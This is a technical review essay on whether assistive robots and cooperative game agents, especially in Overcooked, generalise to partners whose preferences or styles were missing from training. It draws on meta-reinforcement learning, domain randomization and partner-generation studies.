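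Accurate coordinates generalised worse than a code learned from movement. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the coordinates don't capture how a person behaves, so training can distort them arbitrarily. A distorted arrangement can still work for every training patient, since the policy only has to learn what each code means. But a new patient's code must be inferred from their movements, and nothing in the method ensures that patients who move alike get similar codes. In a variant that gives each training patient an arbitrary label, the values between labels are also meaningless. Methods that learned codes by predicting rewards failed to recover the ring too, possibly because a low reward shows that the robot is failing but doesn't identify the patient.

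A simulated person can also hide a robot's weakness by compensating for it. In another task, the robot washes a patch of skin on a person's forearm, and the researchers held out a quarter of the forearm's length from training. PALM again did best, but by a smaller margin. The researchers think a robot could succeed just by keeping contact with the forearm while the person turns it to help.

The researchers simulated all the test people with the same procedure they used for the training people. The test people were also close to the training population. In the circle task, no held-out target was more than 45 degrees from the edge of the trained range. He et al. say that PALM works best near its training population, and it has no fallback policy for other cases.

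### Inventing the missing tasks

Later work in meta-reinforcement learning tries to fill in the missing tasks during training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, create virtual tasks by mixing the codes of real ones:

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

If all the weights are positive, the virtual task lies between the three real tasks. The method also allows weights from −1/3 to 5/3, so the virtual task can lie somewhat beyond them. This is useful only if the codes are arranged in the same way as the tasks, so the researchers train the encoder to make the distance between two codes match how much the tasks differ in their rewards and in the effects of actions. Another network then generates rewards and outcomes for the virtual task, and the policy trains on them.

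In one of their tests, a robot arm had to reach a goal in a box-shaped space. The researchers divided the box into 125 cells, trained the agents on goals in the central 27 and tested them on the centres of the other 98. The new method succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for RL², a standard recurrent agent. When the arm had to push an object to the goal, the rates were 92 and 38 per cent. RL² had reached 98 per cent on the pushing task when it trained on the whole box, so the narrower training greatly reduced its success rate.

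The test goals were slightly outside the trained region, at most a tenth of the box's width beyond its edge along each dimension. Most of the study's other tests used new tasks that fell between training tasks, such as running speeds between two trained ranges. One exception was a simulated four-legged robot that trained on only two perpendicular directions and then had to walk in directions up to 45 degrees beyond them.

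These agents also see rewards while they explore a new task, as is usual in meta-reinforcement learning, and those rewards can reveal a wrong guess about the goal.

Mixing tasks also cannot produce every new preference. In the paperclip example, the values of the two items, θ and 1 − θ, add up to one in any mixture, so no mixture gives a person who dislikes both. Giving some people negative weights in the mixture could produce someone who dislikes paperclips, with θ below zero.

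The results are weaker when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in directions from three quarters of the circle and tested it on the remaining quarter, a gap the same size as in He and colleagues' circle task. The average return of their new method fell from 269 for directions within the training range to 59 in the gap. An earlier method, CORRO, fell from 136 to −40. Since the reward measures speed in the target direction, a negative return suggests that the robot tended to walk the wrong way. These agents, too, could observe rewards during the test.

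Theory offers limited reassurance. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds how much an agent's average return can fall between training tasks and test tasks. The part of the bound due to the change in tasks is

√(2 · D(P ‖ Q)) / (1 − γ),

where P is the distribution of training tasks, Q is the distribution of test tasks and γ is the discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ).

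In the earlier case where the simulation leaves out one per cent of real people, D is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The bound then allows a loss of about 14 per cent of the largest possible return, far more than the missing people could cause. For someone from the missing one per cent alone, D is infinite, so the bound gives no more protection than the one from Simchowitz and colleagues.

Liu acknowledges that the divergence can be unbounded and offers a second result that avoids this problem. That result requires the test tasks to be a subset of the training tasks, which excludes the off-support person by assumption. It also suggests that adding training tasks only loosely related to the target may not help. But it only gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that actual performance would suffer.

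### Partners who behave in new ways

The studies of walking and reaching change the goal and involve no other person. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the goal fixed and change the partner. Their agents play a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes for a shared score. Each agent sees only a small part of the kitchen.

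The researchers used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer adapts by reading a long record of its own experience. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the transformer to imitate another agent's actions as that agent improves from beginner to expert. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of past events. The researchers trained both on games with 80 partners that had learned through reinforcement learning, then tested them with four families of partners that followed hand-written rules.

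On familiar kitchen layouts, Algorithm Distillation scored 8.1 on average and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored 7.4, the same as an agent that acted at random. Scores varied widely between partners. The most capable family of partners could do nearly all the work alone, so on four of the six layouts even the random agent scored between 35 and 40 with it. On one difficult layout, with the least capable partners, the two methods lost points for wrong deliveries and scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored zero. The trained agents' scores barely rose over 100 episodes with the same partner.

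In the same situations, the scripted partners and the training partners typically chose different actions more than half the time. This difference cannot fully explain the result. With new partners of the same kind as in training, the agents scored moderately better but still hardly improved with experience. They seem never to have learned to adapt to their partners at all, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how an agent that adapts well to familiar partners would treat an unfamiliar one.

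Jing and colleagues conclude that the transformers fail to infer the partner's policy from the history. Longer histories, larger networks and direct information about the partner's actions helped modestly at most. The training data may also have contributed to the failure, since if one way of playing works reasonably well with most of the 80 training partners, training does little to reward telling them apart.

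### When the partner changes midway

An agent can also keep an explicit list of partner types and update the probability of each as it plays. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called TALENTS that does this, also in a version of *Overcooked*. A network first learns latent codes by predicting the next actions of many simulated players. The system groups these codes into clusters, each representing a style of play, and trains an agent to respond to each cluster.

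During a game, TALENTS gives every cluster a weight w and updates it after each of the partner's actions. It multiplies the weight by pᵑ, where p is the probability that the cluster gave to the action and η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one. With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The system then redistributes a small share α of the total weight equally among the K clusters:

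w ← (1 − α) · w + α/K.

No cluster's weight can therefore fall below α/K, however badly it has predicted so far.

Suppose an agent has watched a tea type make 100 choices, and a coffee type then takes that person's place. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent would typically need about 100 more observations before the two types were equally likely again. If it also redistributes 5 per cent of the weight after each choice, the odds in favour of the tea type never rise much above 35 to 1, and two coffee choices in a row are enough to reverse them.

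Li and colleagues tested this by switching to a partner with a different style halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the redistribution stayed committed to the first partner's style, and its reward dropped in the second half. The full system adjusted to the new partner.

The redistribution helps with a change from one known type to another, but it adds no new types. Li and colleagues state that with a truly novel partner, performance falls no further than that of the best response to the closest training strategy. By design, then, TALENTS responds to an unfamiliar partner as the nearest known type, although the cluster that best predicts the partner's actions may not be the one whose response helps most.

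An agent of this kind can still adapt to some unfamiliar people because they behave like different known types at different times. If it watched the woman from the earlier example for a whole morning and then a whole afternoon, it would serve her the wrong drink only about twice after each switch. It would often treat her as the wrong type if it saw her mornings and afternoons in random order.

The simulated test partners were new but of a kind that had appeared in training, and each had its own mix of preferences for tasks such as boiling rice or washing dishes. TALENTS averaged 431 points with them, compared with 323 for GAMMA, an earlier system that also generates training partners, and 195 for an agent trained to respond to the whole population at once. On a layout with a rigid division of labour, TALENTS did worst, scoring 28 to GAMMA's 41 and the population-trained agent's 70.

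The researchers also recruited 119 people online, and TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores with them than either alternative did. These people were further from the training population than the simulated partners were, since no simulation had produced their styles of play. But the game gave them the same objective as every simulated player, so the study tested how TALENTS handled unfamiliar styles of play, not unfamiliar goals.

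## What happens in cooperative games when a partner wants something new?

In most research with *Overcooked*, including the TALENTS study, every player has the same goal, so it provides little evidence about partners who want something else. One exception is an experiment with a player who cooks only tomato soup. Later work suggests that many failures in this game happen simply because the agents end up in situations they never practised, so the experiment's results may not be direct evidence of how an agent treats an unfamiliar preference.

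*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted the game from a popular video game for research. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

The original version has five kitchens, which pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a narrow loop and have to avoid blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. The game is simple enough that researchers can simulate it quickly and people can play it in a web browser, and it soon became the common test of cooperation with unknown partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI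 Coordination* that more than 700 papers use it for this purpose.

### Agents that expect a perfect partner

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, had produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent while a partner's mistake hurts it. In their example, an agent facing an opponent chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and the agent gets 7 when the opponent blunders. An agent with a partner chooses a move that would earn 8 points if both played perfectly, but the partner blunders and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

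To test this, the researchers recorded people playing together, about 16 games for each kitchen, and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained one agent with this imitation as its partner and others without any human data. When the agents played with 60 people recruited online, the one trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

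The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people coming the other way until those people gave in. The people in both kitchens shared the agents' goal of delivering soup, and only their way of doing it was new.

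### Partners with different skills and habits

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found a way to train more flexible agents without recording human players. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately through self-play. Each starts from different random network weights, so they can settle on different habits. To represent partners with different levels of skill, the method keeps three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it reached half its final score, and the finished one. A new agent then trains to do as well as possible with all 96 partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

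Training with less skilled partners was essential to the co-play agent's performance. When it played with a network that imitated human play, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. The 114 people recruited for the study also scored higher with the co-play agent than with self-play agents or an agent trained on imitations of people, and they preferred it as a partner. The co-play agent divided its work almost evenly between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

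Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward fits badly with how people approach the task. The 96 simulated partners differ in skill, but all were trained on the same reward.

### The player who cooks only tomato soup

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed a possible consequence of this limitation in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen they designed called Distant Tomato. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, and either soup earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. A soup that contains both ingredients earns nothing.

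The researchers trained a pool of partners with Fictitious Co-Play, and all of them converged on onion soup. The agent that trained with this pool also learned to cook only onion soup. The researchers then considered a player who dislikes onions and puts only tomatoes in the pot. The agent ignored the player's actions and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the pool of training partners. Partners with different starting weights move differently, and early versions play badly, but all of them are trained on the game's reward. Preferring tomatoes loses points, so this training does not produce a partner who prefers them. The tomato cook therefore falls outside the training distribution, and a larger pool of the same kind would probably not change that.

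### Simulated partners with hidden goals

Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some of the simulated partners goals of their own. A partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of features of the game,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ.

Most of the features φ record whether an event happens, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The weights w measure how much the partner likes or dislikes each feature. In Distant Tomato, the weight for picking up a tomato can be 0, 10 or 20, and the weight for putting an onion in the pot can be −10, 0 or 10.

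The researchers drew 36 sets of weights at random. For each set, they trained a partner to maximise its hidden reward while a second player maximised the game's reward. Many of the resulting partners behaved alike, so the researchers selected 18 whose behaviour differed widely, judging by how often each event occurred. They added 18 partners trained on the game's reward, and then trained the final agent with this pool of 36. (A more recent method, described in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), varies the partners by penalising them for entering chosen states.)

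Yu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a player to adopt it. Hidden rewards are therefore a very general way to generate partners, but a weighted sum of eleven features, the number used in Distant Tomato, is much less general. The researchers acknowledge that designers need to know the game well to choose suitable events. Because every way of playing fits some reward, an observer cannot tell from a player's actions alone whether the player has an unusual goal or is pursuing the ordinary one in an unusual way.

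In Distant Tomato, the researchers first tested the agent with a scripted player that only put tomatoes in pots. The new agent scored 277.9 points on average, while three agents trained with ordinary pools scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The gap was smaller with a script that divided its time between placing tomatoes and delivering soup. There, the new agent scored 234.6 and the others between 165 and 180. Neither script was in the training pool, but the new agent had trained with partners that preferred tomatoes, and the other agents had not.

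In this kitchen, the designers also helped the agent towards the right response by giving it extra points during training for fetching a tomato when a pot already contained only tomatoes, and for adding it. The other agents could earn the same bonuses but had little opportunity, because their partners cooked onions. The results therefore don't show whether varied partners would have been enough without the bonuses.

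### What happened with real players

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with the different agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. After that, each played 24 games with instructions to score as many points as possible.

During these games in Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained tomatoes an average of 1.41 times, while the other agents never did. It added the wrong ingredient an average of 0.21 times, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. Volunteers generally agreed that it was the best partner in this kitchen.

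The new agent did not help people score more. Averaged over the two starting positions, teams with the new agent earned about 319 points per game and the other teams between 322 and 336, while individual scores varied by roughly 60 to 80 points. People were told to score well, so they all had a reason to cook onion soup, whatever they preferred. The large benefit for a partner set on tomatoes was seen with the scripted player, and the evidence for it from people is limited to rankings and a small number of pots.

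The largest improvement in human scores came in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots. Teams with the new agent averaged 382.5 points, while teams with any other agent averaged at most 323.5. The other agents mostly ignored the middle pot, even when the person tried to use it. Here, practice with partners who had unusual goals made the agent better at handling unfamiliar behaviour from people pursuing the usual goal.

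### Failures in unfamiliar states

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for many failures in the original game, which is that a new partner puts the kitchen in a state the agent never encountered in training. A stranger may move slightly differently or leave plates on several counters. The agent may then stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although it has all the skills it needs to finish the soup.

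A guessing game illustrates the idea. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal. He can always get it right, whichever button Alice presses. But agents trained in pairs failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right with every partner. The game doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree on anything, so the failures came entirely from bulbs that Bob had not seen in training.

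To find out how much of the difficulty in *Overcooked* has this cause, the researchers trained ten agents through self-play. They let every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state from those games. Each agent then trained with copies of itself in games that began from the saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. The agents practised dealing with the situations that strangers create, but they couldn't develop shared conventions because they never trained with each other.

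The table gives average scores for ordinary self-play and for self-play from saved states.

| Kitchen | Ordinary, with own copy | Ordinary, with strangers | Saved states, with own copy | Saved states, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
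| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The coordination gap is the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar partners. The extra practice reduced it from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mostly from unfamiliar states, which is reasonable for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. But more than half the gap remained in Coordination Ring, partly because the agents also improved with their own copies. Their score with unfamiliar partners still doubled there.

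An earlier study found the same weakness without any partners. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained controllers with the same goal for simulated walking robots, then had each one take over partway through another's run. On a humanoid robot, controllers trained with a common method called PPO failed after 81.6 per cent of these handovers, but only 3.9 per cent of the time when the original controller carried on. For a second method, SAC, the figures were 38.0 and 0.9 per cent.

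Each controller kept its balance by holding the robot's upper body in a particular posture, and many could not recover from a posture that another controller used. When SAC controllers also practised from states saved earlier in their own training, their failure rate after handovers fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent. No one's preferences changed in this experiment, so an agent can do very badly after a stranger's actions without misunderstanding what the stranger wants.

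Agents may also resemble each other more closely than they resemble people. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Gessler and colleagues found no gap between self-play agents. In the same kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents wait at the wrong pot while a person filled the other. The two studies trained their agents differently, but the contrast suggests that a small gap between agents does not guarantee a small gap with people.

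### What practice in every state would leave unsolved

Practice in unfamiliar states would probably have prevented many of the spoiled soups in Distant Tomato. If a training game starts with two tomatoes in the pot, adding a third earns 20 points and adding an onion earns nothing. An agent that practises from this state should therefore learn to add a tomato, even without any information about a partner's preferences. The most striking failure in the study by Yu and colleagues may thus have come from a lack of experience with half-finished tomato soup. Neither they nor Gessler and colleagues tested this directly, since the experiment with saved states used only the original kitchens, which have no tomatoes.

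Suppose the pot is empty, every partner insists on one kind of soup, and a share q of them insist on tomatoes. Ignoring the extra walking, the agent earns an average of 20 · (1 − q) points if it starts with an onion and 20 · q if it starts with a tomato. When all the training partners cook onions, q is zero and the onion is always correct. However often the agent practises from this state, it will keep starting with an onion, and a partner who insists on tomatoes will then spoil the soup by adding one.

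The agent could wait for its partner to add the first ingredient, but that takes time. To do better, it must remember what this partner put in earlier pots, and it must have trained with partners for whom that memory was useful. The agents in the experiment with saved states had no memory, so they could not distinguish two partners who had left the kitchen in the same state.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered whether agents fail with new partners because they reach unfamiliar states, but results from one of their agents are evidence that this isn't the full explanation. The agent, a planner, recalculated the best joint plan for both cooks after every step. It could do this from any position, so no state was unfamiliar to it. Its score still fell sharply when its partner was a network that imitated people, largely because it wrongly predicted that the partner would move as efficiently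 as possible. Giving the planner an exact model of its partner improved the score. These calculations were feasible in only two kitchens.

Gessler and colleagues created OvercookedV2 to provide problems of this kind. Players see only part of the kitchen, and the required recipe varies. In some kitchens, only one player can see the recipe and must communicate it to the other. Agents trained through self-play invent signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Two agents may use the same signal for different recipes, so the right response to a given state depends on the partner.

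In a simple kitchen of this type, where wrong deliveries lose points, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with strangers. Practice from saved states raised the score with strangers only to −17. An agent trained through Fictitious Co-Play did better with strangers, at 46, but scored only 64 with its own copy, possibly because it had trained with a pool of other agents and never with itself.

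Practice from saved states helped much more in a kitchen where one player shows the other what to make by starting to cook it. The score with strangers there rose from 36 to 112. Tomatoes in a pot give the same kind of clue, so this result supports the idea that a well-practised agent would help with a tomato soup that someone else had started. But in a larger kitchen of the same type, the score rose only from 40 to 60.

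The recipe in OvercookedV2 plays a role similar to θ in an assistance game, but the test recipes come from the same list used in training. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can communicate about familiar goals rather than new ones.

Another recent result suggests that conflicting conventions are a separate problem from unfamiliar states. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a coordination gap between game-playing programs that language models wrote independently and that followed incompatible strategies. The programs did not learn from practice in particular states, so a lack of such practice is unlikely to explain the gap.

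Zhang and colleagues studied a task in which two agents have to meet at one of two goal locations. Self-play agents trained with many goal arrangements did well with new arrangements but scored lower with new partners. An agent trained with many arrangements and many partners scored about twice as high when both were new. Training with both also produced the highest scores when agents played *Overcooked* with 73 people. People do not all follow one convention. In an experiment with 25 players, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the convention from ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

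### When the partner's goal earns no points

In Distant Tomato, an agent that had practised in every state and could predict every partner perfectly would help the tomato cook, because tomato soup earns points. It would have no reason to help someone who wanted a soup with both onions and tomatoes.

In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the final agent trains on the game's reward even when its partner has a different goal. Yu and colleagues could, for example, reward a simulated partner for adding an ingredient that makes a soup worthless. An agent that trains with this partner learns to earn points despite the partner's actions. It may become very good at predicting a person who wants to make such a soup, and use this skill to stop them.

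An assistance game removes this conflict during training by calculating the agent's reward from the simulated person's own θ. If the designers of Distant Tomato had done this and included partners who like mixed soup, the agent would have earned points for helping to make it. But practising in every state cannot make up for a θ that was missing from training. If the robot from the scratching task practised moving its hand over the whole arm, it might become less clumsy with a patient whose wrist itches, but it would not learn to scratch there.

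## Does a wider range of simulated people solve the problem?

If a preference is missing from training, the obvious remedy is to simulate a wider range of people. Robot engineers do something similar with physics. Their simulators are slightly inaccurate, so they vary the errors during training, and the robots often cope with the real world. Whether the same approach works for people depends on why it works for physics.

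### How randomization prepares a robot for the real world

In domain randomization, engineers first match a simulator to the real machine as closely as they can. They then vary whatever they remain unsure about, such as friction or the appearance of objects, drawing new values for every training episode. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, the initial matching matters because it ensures that the varied simulators cover the real world. The early successes it describes include camera-based controllers for a small drone, which Sadeghi and Levine trained in 2016 using only synthetic images, and a robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation in 2018 to manipulate objects with its fingers.

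The same analysis explains when this should work. It measures success by the sim-to-real gap,

Gap(π) = V\* − V(π),

where V(π) is the total reward that the trained policy π earns in the real world and V\* is what the best possible policy would earn there. Suppose there are M simulators, all equally likely in training, and one of them matches the real world exactly. Suppose also that some policy comes within C points of the best possible reward in every simulator. Its shortfalls then add up to at most M · C. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average reward, which is also the one with the smallest total shortfall, so its total is at most M · C as well. No shortfall can be negative, so the shortfall in any single simulator, including the one that matches the real world, is at most M · C.

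To find a suitable C, the analysis uses a policy that tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that don't fit what it observes, and then does what is best in the one that remains. If the simulators differ clearly, the gap grows very slowly, in proportion to a power of log H, where H is the number of steps. If they are hard to tell apart, the gap grows roughly with the square root of H, so the average loss per step still shrinks towards zero. A policy without memory can't achieve this in the worst case, because it can't identify which world it is in.

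These guarantees need two conditions that matter a great deal for people. The agent must be able to recover from its mistakes, meaning that it can get from any state to any other in a limited time. The real world must also be one of the simulated ones, an assumption that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes too. For a continuous range of simulators, the bound becomes

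Gap ≤ C/ν + L · ε,

where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real world, and L limits how much the policy's reward can differ between two nearby simulators. If one simulator in a hundred is close enough, the first term is 100 · C. If none is, ν is zero and the bound gives no protection at all.

### Where people differ from friction

Friction changes what an action does. Suppose a robot carries tea across a floor that may be dry or wet. Moving fast earns 10 points on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it spills the tea and earns nothing. Moving slowly earns 8 points on either. A robot that always moves slowly never scores more than 2 points below the best choice for that floor, and it doesn't need to know which floor it is on.

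A preference changes which outcome is good. Suppose the robot instead looks after a home office for either Ada, who wants the papers on her desk filed, or Ben, who wants his left exactly where they are.

| Robot's action | Points if it works for Ada | Points if it works for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| File all the papers | 10 | −10 |
| Leave all the papers | −10 | 10 |
| File half the papers | 0 | 0 |
| Watch for a day, then act | 9 | 9 |

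In the first three rows, Ben loses whatever Ada gains. The same is true if the robot chooses among these actions at random, so unless it finds out whom it works for, it can guarantee them no more than 0 points each, 10 less than either could have had. Filing half the papers gives neither person what they want, though it may look cautious. The last row assumes that a day of watching subtracts one point and that Ada and Ben behave differently enough that day for the robot to tell them apart.

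Physical differences can also call for opposite actions. A drone has to lean left in one crosswind and right in another. But the drone can sense that it is drifting, and drifting is bad in every simulator because the goal never changes. If the robot files Ben's papers, however, the desk looks the way Ada would want it. Only Ben's reaction shows that something is wrong, and the robot must already have learned what that reaction means.

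*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* notes that its results extend easily to simulators with different rewards. For an assistant, this extension covers simulated people only to the extent that their behaviour reveals what they want, because the policies in the analysis choose actions based on a history of states and actions that does not include rewards. If two people want opposite things but behave identically, no history can distinguish them, and every policy must do badly with at least one of them.

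### An experiment with 630 simulated patients

Assistax, the assistive robotics benchmark from Hinckeldey and colleagues, directly tests whether a robot can handle new preferences. It has five tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm in bed, feeding, brushing teeth and lifting a weak arm. For each task, the researchers trained 630 simulated patients with different preferences and disabilities. They trained each patient together with its own robot, then discarded the robot.

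A patient's preferences about force, speed and contacts affect the robot's reward. The robot earns the full speed reward inside the patient's preferred range, and outside it earns

exp( −(x − c)² / 2w² )

of that reward, where x is the robot's speed, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. If a patient likes speeds between 0.05 and 0.11 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.14 earns about 14 per cent. Each patient also has weights for how much each preference matters. The preference rewards together make up between 30 and 50 per cent of the most the robot could earn, depending on the task.

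In their main test, the researchers trained a new robot with the five patients who gave the most weight to speed, then tested it on the other 625. They made the test hard on purpose by keeping the overlap between the two groups as small as possible. The robot scored clearly lower with the new patients, and almost all of the loss came from the preference rewards. It could still do the tasks, but not in the way the new patients liked.

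The robot had no memory, so it could not learn from the patient's earlier reactions. But it was given the patient's preferred ranges and weights as seven numbers in every episode, so it failed to use information it already had. One likely reason is that it saw only five sets of these numbers in training, too few to learn what each number meant. The weights also add up to a fixed total, so when a patient cared most about speed, the robot may have had little to gain from getting the force right.

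The gap shrank significantly when the researchers trained the robot with more patients, or chose the training patients uniformly from the whole population. This is good evidence that wider sampling helps when the new preferences are new values of familiar quantities. But part of the improvement may come from the robot learning a compromise that suits most patients. Under Assistax's sampling rules, a constant force of 2 newtons falls within the preferred range of about 86 per cent of patients, and a constant speed of 0.08 metres per second suits about 84 per cent. Because so many patients' preferences overlap, a robot could learn to touch everyone this way without using the seven numbers.

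### Making the partners more varied

In cooperative games, researchers have tried to widen the training population without listing every kind of partner by hand. An early method rewarded the partners for acting differently from one another. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, gave each simulated partner the reward

R − α · ln π̄(a | s),

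where R is the game's reward, π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the population's members give to action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. If the population takes an action 10 per cent of the time, −ln π̄ is 2.3, compared with 0.1 for an action it takes 90 per cent of the time. The final agent then trains with all the partners, and more often with those it finds difficult. When people recruited online played *Overcooked* with this agent, the teams scored higher on average than teams with earlier agents, and about as high as two people playing together.

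Zhao and colleagues describe their method as domain randomization over partners. Their performance guarantee requires a training partner whose behaviour is close to the person's. The bonus doesn't ensure this, because it rewards variety in individual actions, which random movement also provides. The entropy of a population's average behaviour can reach its maximum even if every member wants the same soup. In one kitchen, with the two largest values of α, this entropy reached 1.791. The maximum for the game's six actions is ln 6, or 1.792, so the population as a whole chose every action about equally often.

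*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) creates new partners by mixing existing ones. At each step, a mixed partner chooses its action from a weighted average of several partners' action probabilities, and the weights change throughout training. A separate network estimates from past games whether the current partner's skill is low, medium or high, and the agent adjusts its play to match. This agent did better than earlier ones with both simulated and real players.

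However, mixing actions is different from mixing preferences. Suppose one partner always adds onions to the pot and another always adds tomatoes. If an equal mixture of the two fills a pot alone, choosing each ingredient at random, it will add three of the same ingredient only a quarter of the time and spoil the other soups. The mixture also can't take an action that none of the original partners would take in the same situation, because each of them gives that action a probability of zero, and so does their average.

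### Learning to generate partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed population of training partners with a model that generates new ones. The method, GAMMA, starts by recording many games. One network learns to compress each player's behaviour into 16 numbers, and a second learns to reproduce the player's actions from those numbers. Giving the second network random numbers then produces new partners, many of which behave in ways that fall between those of the recorded players. The final agent trains with a new partner in every game.

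The researchers tested this with 80 people in two kitchens. In one, Multi-Strategy Counter, which they designed, players can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient ruins the dish. The table compares agents trained directly with different partners to agents trained with a generator that learned from the same partners. "Incompatible partners" come from CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. CoMeDi looks for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with each other.

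| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generator | Multi-Strategy Counter, direct | Multi-Strategy Counter, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| Incompatible partners | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recordings of people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

The generator helped significantly in six of the eight comparisons. The differences were not significant for the maximum-entropy partners in Counter Circuit or the recordings of people in Multi-Strategy Counter.

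The incompatible partners did so badly in Multi-Strategy Counter because none of them used tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin a pot together and leave the game stuck, and CoMeDi avoids putting such pairs in the same population. Liang and colleagues sum up the result as "garbage in, garbage out", because the generator that learned from these partners could create endless new onion cooks but none that used tomatoes.

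In the same kitchen, an agent trained with an imitation of real people, based on only 38 recorded games, scored 85, well above any agent trained directly with simulated partners. A combined version learned from simulated partners first and then concentrated on codes similar to those of real players. It had the highest average score in both kitchens (91 and 93), although its lead over the agent trained with the imitation was not significant in Multi-Strategy Counter. A few recordings can contain a way of playing that a large simulated population lacks.

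### Searching for difficult partners

A generator that draws codes at random may mostly produce partners the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to search for codes that produce difficult partners. They describe this method, called GOAT, in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*.

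If the adversary simply looked for partners that lead to low scores, it would favour useless ones. When the researchers tried this, it settled on partners such as one that stood still in a corner. GOAT instead looks for high regret, which it defines as

regret = V(partner, partner) − V(partner, agent),

where V is the expected score of a pair of players. Suppose a tomato cook scores 80 with its own copy but only 30 with the agent. Its regret is 50, so it is worth practising with. A partner that stands in the corner might score 0 with its own copy and 25 with the agent, which gives a regret of −25. The adversary ignores it, although the team's score is lower than with the tomato cook. The generator's weights also stay fixed during the search, so the adversary can't teach partners to sabotage the game.

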